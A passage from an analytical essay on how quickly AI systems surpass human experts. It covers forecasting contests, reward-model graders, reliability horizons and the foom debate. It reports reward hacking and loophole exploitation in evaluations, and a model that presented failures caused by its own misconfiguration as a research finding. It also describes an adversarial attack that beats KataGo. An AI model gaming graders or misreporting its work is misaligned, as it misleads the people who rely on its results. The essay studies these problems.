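where N is the number of trials, d is how long each one takes and m is how many run at once. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used 4.9 million games. If each trial took a week and 1,000 ran at once, that many trials would take 4,900 weeks, or about 94 years. At $1,000 each, they would cost $4.9 billion.

Running more trials at once helps only up to a point, because later trials have to use what the system learned from earlier ones. AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million games in 196 batches of 25,000. A project that needed 196 rounds of week-long trials would take almost four years, even with unlimited laboratories.

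A field with slow trials has to manage with far fewer of them, and simulation is one way to do so. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand called Dactyl to turn a block, using about 100 years of simulated practice that took roughly two days to compute. The engineers varied the friction, object sizes and other conditions so that the network couldn't rely on the details of any one simulation, and the skill then worked on a real hand. Language models can also write simulators as ordinary code from a game's rules and records of play, and researchers have extended this to games with hidden cards, such as poker. But building an accurate simulator requires knowing how the real thing behaves, and nobody knows this well enough to simulate events such as a competitor's board meeting.

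Skills learned on other tasks can also replace trials on a new one. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* criticizes "pure RL", in which a system starts knowing only which actions are possible. People almost never learn this way. Someone learning a new board game already understands turns, territory and traps, and a language model likewise starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training.

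Finally, a system can learn more from each trial, as KataGo did by also predicting which player would own each point of the board. A comparison with people suggests there may be much room for improvement. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

If these methods together cut the number of trials by a factor of 1,000, the 94 years would become about five weeks, as long as the number of rounds fell too. So even where trials are slow, a system could still go from novice to expert quickly if it can learn enough without them.

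### Comparing fields

The entries below are rough, since every field contains easier and harder tasks.

| Field | Data to start from | Cost of a trial | Delay | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | None needed | A little computing | About a minute | Complete |
| Formal mathematics | Libraries of checked proofs | A little computing | Seconds to minutes | Complete on validity, less on importance |
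| Programming | Huge amounts of public code | A little computing | Seconds to hours | High where tests are thorough |
| Protein structure | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 | Laboratory work | Months or years | High |
| Forecasting | Years of news with known outcomes | Computing, for past events | None for past events, days to years for new ones | High if the question is precise |
| Household robotics | Few recordings of robots at work | Robot time, repairs and supervision | Minutes | High for simple chores |
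| Laboratory science | Papers, but few records of failures | Materials and staff time | Days to months | Often unclear why something failed |
| Strategy and taste | Many examples, few with a known best choice | A real decision or an expert's time | Years, or no answer at all | Low |

Formal mathematics comes closest to Go. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules of logic. It can check millions of attempts to the same standard. However, it can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether the theorem is worth proving. Mathematics also has no opponent that always matches the network's strength, so developers have to supply problems of the right difficulty.

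Tests give programmers something similar, but a test covers only the cases its author thought of. A program meant to sort any list could pass ten tests by storing the ten right answers. Training on weak tests would reward models for such shortcuts, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

Protein structure prediction shows how a field with slow feedback can produce a sudden success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. By 2020, biologists had been depositing measured structures in the public Protein Data Bank for nearly five decades. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these structures over a few weeks. In the 2020 CASP contest, which tests predictions against structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published,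 AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Scientists regard a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that other people had already paid to determine in the laboratory, rather than by its own trial and error there. It also used databases of related proteins, because positions in a chain that tend to change together across species are often close together in the folded shape. The training took weeks, but it relied on decades of laboratory work, and a field without a similar archive of results would have to build one before it could train a network this way.

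Household robotics has bigger difficulties than delay. If an attempt takes five minutes, including the time to put everything back, 100 robots could make 4.9 million attempts in about 170 days. But robots break, someone has to supervise them, and success in one kitchen may not carry over to the next. Cloth, liquids and clutter are also hard to simulate accurately. Robots have a 12% success rate on real household tasks, which is worse than most human novices.

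Laboratory experiments are slow, and their results are ambiguous. When one fails, the idea may be wrong, a chemical may have spoiled, or someone may have made a mistake. Scientists publish few of their failures, so a network has few examples to learn from. It learns more easily the parts of the work that people write down, which may be why language models could diagnose failed experiments from written descriptions before they could do it well from photographs.

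### Forecasting

These examples suggest a rule: expect neural networks to go from novice to expert quickly where feedback is quick and automatic, and slowly elsewhere. Forecasting world events is a hard case for this rule. Outcomes may take months to arrive, and each one is only weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Important kinds of events can also be rare. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of presidential elections, which happen only every four years.

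Scores on individual forecasts are noisy. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% gets an average score of 0.21, and an overconfident forecast of 90% gets 0.25. But when the event happens, the overconfident forecast scores better (0.01 against 0.09), so on a single question the worse forecast usually gets the better score. It takes about 84 such questions before the average difference is twice its standard error.

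Despite this, AI systems nearly caught up with professionals in little over a year. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions as teams. A direct comparison is necessary because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record means little if the questions are easy. The bots' score on a question is

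100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

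The results come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was typically about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. At −0.26, the figure is 99.7%, and the difference between the bots and the professionals is far too small to be statistically significant. The first four contests showed no improvement, so nobody could have predicted this result from them.

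### How the bots caught up

Developers can train a language model to forecast without waiting for new events, by asking it about events that happened after its training data ends. The developers already know the outcomes, but the model doesn't. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of a country by a certain date. Reinforcement learning on these questions made a model with 8 billion parameters competitive with much larger commercial ones.

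Filtering the questions made training much more effective. More than 40% of the selected questions contained hints about their answers, even though the instructions prohibited this. Training on these questions without removing the hints made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for them. When the hints were removed but the other filters were skipped, the model needed three times as much data and compute to reach the same performance.

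A model can also learn from the same event several times. In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model forecast each event from several earlier dates, searching only the news available by then. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On new events, the share of outcomes it predicted correctly rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. The model got better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

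The same experiments show how a small flaw in the reward can teach a model to report the wrong probabilities. A common training method has a model make several attempts at a question, then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Developers often divide each attempt's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this can distort probabilities, because the spread may depend on which outcome occurs. If two outcomes have chances of 70% and 30%, and scores are twice as spread out when the second one occurs, the method pushes the model towards reporting about 82% and 18%. In tests, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

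Other teams report similar gains from training on past outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%, and the model then did better than one seven times its size. Models can also learn from live events, though this is messier. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks questions each evening and looks up the answers the next evening. Over five days, it discarded an average of 36% of the questions because it could not find their answers on time. This could bias training towards events that news sites report promptly.

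Training on outcomes probably explains only part of the contest results. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that seven of the ten best bots in the spring contest came from hobbyists, who mostly built on general-purpose models. Apart from Metaculus itself, all of the top ten makers who answered a survey used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. This suggests that much of the improvement was transfer from tasks with faster feedback, on which models had learned to search, calculate and weigh evidence.

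The procedures around the models also improved. In mid-2025 a simple Metaculus bot, which searched the news and then gave a model one standard prompt, finished second out of 96. By spring 2026 the best such bot finished 18th out of 173. Developers had learned to have models ask follow-up questions and combine several forecasts. They could also test changes without waiting a whole season, because Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes a small contest every two weeks.

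The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close to doing so. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but contest results are consistent with his newer view. A bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished in the top two places.

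### How far the forecasting result goes

On ForecastBench, another series of questions, models had overtaken the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with them. That would be a fast rise from the public's level to that of superforecasters, although it is unclear exactly when models passed the public.

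The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters also see the current market price, which none of 527 entrants has demonstrably beaten. A system could therefore do well by staying close to that price, even with little forecasting skill.

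Bots and professionals may also be at parity because both are near the limit of how well anyone can forecast. Some events are unpredictable, and Chandak and colleagues note that nobody knows where that limit lies. If professionals were already close to it, bots would catch up but could never pull far ahead the way Go programs did. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

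Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that the questions in the Metaculus contests are all short-term, which is a stronger objection. Past events can't easily fill this gap. To have a model practise ten-year forecasts on known outcomes, developers would first have to train it only on data at least ten years old, so that the data didn't reveal those outcomes. The model would also have far fewer independent outcomes to learn from, since a single war or recession can decide hundreds of questions. Fast progress at forecasting next month's events is therefore weak evidence about ten-year forecasts.

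### When a model does the grading

Many tasks never produce an outcome that a computer can look up, but developers can still train on another model's grades. The easiest version is answer matching, in which the grader is given the right answer and checks whether the response means the same thing. Chandak and colleagues used one grader for training and another for testing. The two agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found their grades correct at least 95% of the time.

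There is no single right answer when the task is to write an essay or a business plan. Some developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a grader, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Others ask experts to write a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do, and have a language model check an answer against each item. A rubric for medical advice might require a warning about a drug interaction. Rubrics break a vague judgement into smaller ones that are easier to check. But experts can leave things out, and an answer can satisfy every item and still be bad advice.

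Graders like these can work well at first and fail later. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an impressive but invented reference, that scores higher than any honest answer. If a developer picks the best-scoring of ten attempts, the chance of picking one with the trick is about 1%. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. The same grader fails more often because the search covers more attempts. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it strengthens whatever scores well, so a flawed grader can look safe in a short trial run.

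OpenAI researchers measured this effect in 2022. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller graders to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a smaller grader, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Using larger graders, or training them on more data, delayed the fall. Developers can also collect fresh human judgements as the system changes, but this brings back some of the cost the grader was supposed to remove.

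Grading can encourage guessing even when every grade is correct. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Margondai and colleagues cite research that attributes models' confident errors partly to such grading. Chandak and colleagues instead had the model state a probability with each answer, and rewarded both accuracy and a version of the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone made the probabilities less reliable, while rewarding only the Brier score discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions.

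A learned grader may also reject good ideas that the people it learned from don't understand, a problem Silver and Sutton raised about human judges. Still, people can often recognise work they couldn't produce, so a system trained on their judgements may surpass them.

Where judges disagree, it may be unclear what surpassing the experts would mean. In GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work in 44 occupations, experienced professionals compared the results without knowing who had produced them. According to Margondai and colleagues, these professionals agreed with one another only to a limited extent. Suppose judges typically split 70 to 30 over two good designs. A system that always produced the majority's favourite would win only 70% of individual judgements, which would cap its lead at 147 Elo points.

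Strategy is harder still to grade, because a company or government usually gets to try only one plan. If it succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the leaders were wise or lucky, because nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have achieved. A system could learn to write plans that experienced executives prefer, but unless their preferences also predicted results, it would only be learning to persuade them.

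## Does beating experts on one test mean beating them at the whole job?

In October 2017, soon after DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero results, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over what a machine's mastery of Go implied about the rest of human work. They had been debating since 2008 whether one AI system could improve so fast that it outperformed the rest of the world combined, an outcome nicknamed "foom".

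In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. DeepMind discarded the Go tactics that people had spent centuries developing and teaching to children, and got a stronger player. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected slow progress because each field needs its own knowledge and components, which many companies would have to develop. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design and came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go allows self-play, but he thought such a result would be unlikely if Hanson were right.

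Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more tool in a long series. Computers already had simple, general methods that outperformed people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. Most software problems still needed complicated combinations of these tools, and he expected that any system able to do most of the work in an economy would need them too. He thought average progress across all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

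If Yudkowsky is right, one simple kind of system should take on more and more kinds of work without separate components for each. If Hanson is right, every new field should need a lot of extra engineering, and no single developer should get far ahead. One game is weak evidence either way, since Hanson also expected some tasks to have simple solutions.

General-purpose models provide better evidence. The range of tasks they can do supports Yudkowsky's view, and Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data and build a website. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. Genewein and colleagues list other AI achievements, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow,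 a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the core of the Linux operating system.

Other evidence favours Hanson, although a simple method has turned out to be much more general than he expected. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models depended on human knowledge, and no developer has left the others behind, as he predicted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's best model had tied one of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, just below the leaders. In cybersecurity, the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

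Neither man questioned how well AlphaGo Zero played Go. Later research showed that even a program far stronger than the best human players can have serious weaknesses.

### A superhuman player that an amateur can beat

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacking program played against it repeatedly and learned from the results. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

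The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. More search doesn't solve the problem. The attacker could still beat KataGo when it made 10 million trips down its search tree for each move, compared with 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

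The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but ordinary amateurs easily beat the attacker, which is not good at Go in general. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. A 97% win rate would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore above every human player, including the amateurs who beat it.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions. One won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% against the May version, even when KataGo searched heavily. The lower win rates suggest the extra training helped. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type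 of network, but new attackers beat both. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which people can handle easily.

KataGo is still far better than any person against an opponent who just plays good Go. In other fields, how much a weakness like this matters depends on whether anyone is looking for it. A system that detects fraud or guards a network faces opponents who search for its weaknesses, so its worst performance can matter more than its average. A weather forecasting system has no such opponents.

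### Right once and right every time

Language models have weaknesses that show up even when no one is trying to exploit them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, a model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants.

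The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four attempts at a family of questions, they always got at least one right, but their average fell to 85.8% when all four had to be right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent, at 92.4%.

Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), which is close to the measured figure.

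The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. An accountant's AI assistant might therefore rarely make these errors when working from spreadsheets, but make them every day when reading photographs of receipts.

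### From test questions to real work

Most jobs also need skills that no short question can test, such as deciding which result matters. Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own work and graded the output by the standard it uses for its staff. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

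A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected all of this work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement.

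A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of tests. Two Claude models did reach the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so having a model check itself may not fix these problems.

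These results came within weeks of AI proofs that solved problems mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In mathematics, one correct proof in many attempts is enough. But a research article has to be acceptable in every respect, and Epoch needs to be able to rely on the first version it receives.

The results don't necessarily mean that automation is far off. Epoch removes tasks that models can already do, such as making a basic chart, which it now partly automates. Models therefore fail every remaining task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, though the tasks may have differed.

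A model can also be useful well before it meets the standard for working alone. Suppose a task takes an employee five hours, and checking a model's attempt takes one hour. If the employee does the task from scratch whenever the attempt is unacceptable, using the model saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than 20% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the average falls from five hours to three and a half, though the employee still does much of the job.

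### The slowest part of a job

A model's performance can vary greatly within a single occupation. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) counts an answer as a full pass only if it meets every requirement. Averaged across models, the full-pass rate was 44.2% in health law, 32.2% in administrative law and 14.9% in family law, where the best model reached only 24.4%. Models also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting legal sources (20.4%, against 29.9% for other questions). This gap remained after the researchers controlled for the number of requirements and sources. A lawyer who handles all these matters would find the same model much less reliable in some cases than in others.

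Machines may surpass experts at a whole job years after they surpass them at a typical task within it. Suppose a job has ten essential tasks, and the dates at which machines overtake experts at them are spread at random over ten years. On average, machines will overtake experts at a given task after five years and at the last task after about nine (10 × 10/11). A forecaster who judged by a typical task would predict that machines will surpass experts at the whole job about four years too early.

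Employers can use machines sooner by reorganising the work so that people do only the tasks machines are bad at. But this changes the job, and the remaining human tasks may limit how much work the whole team can finish.

Results on broader tests of professional work depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Margondai and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's GDPval, graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the experts' in just under half of the comparisons, about three times the figure for the 2024 models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so its overall rank would have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model for programming.

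These comparisons usually exclude physical work and dealing with people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. Mollick points out that the definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

### How reliability changes the date

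The usual time horizon requires only a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to calculate the effect of a stricter requirement. Suppose a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p(t) = 0.5^(t / h)

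where h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so a system that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. To find the length it can complete 80% of the time, set p(t) to 0.8 and solve:

t / h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

A system that completes one-hour tasks half the time can therefore complete only 19-minute tasks 80% of the time.

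METR measured a larger drop than Ord's formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the formula predicts about three times.

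The difference matters more at higher levels of reliability. The table shows the length of task that a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, could complete at each success rate. The middle column uses METR's logistic curve, and the last uses a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe failure rates that rise or fall over time. Both curves match the fourfold drop at 80%.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
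|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 4.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |

If the drop at 80% is sixfold, the last two figures in the bottom row become about six minutes and three minutes. METR's original paper says its data were too limited to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%, so at the level of reliability many jobs need, the choice between these curves is largely a guess.

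Machines also overtake people later when the standard is stricter. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the same formula gives delays of about 6 months and 22 months. If a system completed week-long tasks half the time in late 2026, then on that trend a later system would complete them 99% of the time in the second half of 2028.

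A fair comparison has to hold people to the same standard, and experts also fail at long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant throughout a task, they would succeed only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours.) People's success may fall more slowly because they are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Averaging may also contribute, since the data combine people of different ability and the most able keep succeeding at long tasks.

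If people do hold up better on long tasks, machines will overtake them on short tasks first. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a test of AI research, in which the best systems scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the systems. These results date from early 2025 or before, and time horizons have grown many times over since then, but they show that whether experts beat AI systems at the same kind of work can depend on how much time both have.

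### Do failures become less likely as a task goes on?

Ord has since concluded that the constant failure rate is probably wrong. Gus Hamilton found that a Weibull curve with a falling failure rate fits METR's data better. With that curve, systems do better than the constant-rate formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

A system's failure rate can appear to fall during a task because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a system completes the easier half of one-hour tasks 90% of the time and the harder half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. If its failure rate is constant within each group, it will complete 81% of the easier two-hour tasks and 1% of the harder ones. The average is 41%, compared with the 25% expected from a single constant rate, even though its chance of failure never falls during any task.

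*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations, and shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help tell them apart. In METR's data, repeated attempts didn't clearly show failures becoming less likely during a task for any model. For five leading models in an earlier dataset, they suggested that failures became more likely, though this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

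Zhao cites a finding that the 50% horizon becomes only about 2.3 times shorter when a model has to succeed in four attempts out of four. It would become four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant. Models therefore tend to succeed repeatedly at some tasks and fail repeatedly at others. An employer who learns which tasks are which can get much better reliability than the model's average.

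Other sets of tasks give different patterns. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success rates fell by a roughly constant proportion as tasks got longer, as Ord's original formula predicts. They fell fastest on tasks in which one wrong edit spoils every later step. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, while a constant proportional decline would predict 33%. But the average for all ten models was 50.5% on the longer tasks, above the 34% that their average on short tasks would predict. The higher average may be another effect of mixing, in this case of strong and weak models.

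Harder tasks can also make a model less consistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed at least once with the share it completed every time. The gap was 9 percentage points on the ordinary tasks and 27 on compound versions of them. So no single conversion from a 50% success rate to a 99% one will work for every job.

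### Is ability a single line?

All these comparisons assume that it makes sense to place a system somewhere between novice and expert. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that this assumption fails for intelligence in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each should count, so two equally reasonable scoring systems could rank the same minds differently.

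The same difficulty can arise in a job with only two parts. Suppose a novice scores 0 and an expert scores 100 on each part, while a machine scores 140 on one and 20 on the other.

| Weight on the machine's stronger part | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 104 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 30% | 56 |

With the same abilities, the machine is already past the expert under the top weighting but only a little over halfway from novice to expert under the bottom one.

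People can often be roughly ranked by ability because certain abilities tend to go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman skill and surprising errors even within the same field. They think AI may never go through a stage where its abilities resemble an ordinary person's. If so, an AI's passing a novice at one task would be weak evidence of how well it does the other tasks that human novices learn at the same time.

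They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single failure. People fall for optical illusions, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, KataGo's inability to recognize rings of stones doesn't show that it is bad at Go, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model can run an office.

The argument is weaker if AI systems' abilities are also correlated, and to some extent they are. Epoch AI can combine many tests into one index because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. But the index leaves out differences that matter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The 17-point gap on Epoch's test of real work between two models with similar overall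 scores is stronger evidence, because it concerns tasks an employer would want done.

An occupation is easier to measure than general intelligence because employers and customers decide much of what it includes. A hospital can list its radiologists' tasks, set a minimum standard for each, and check whether a machine meets them all, without having to combine the results into one score.
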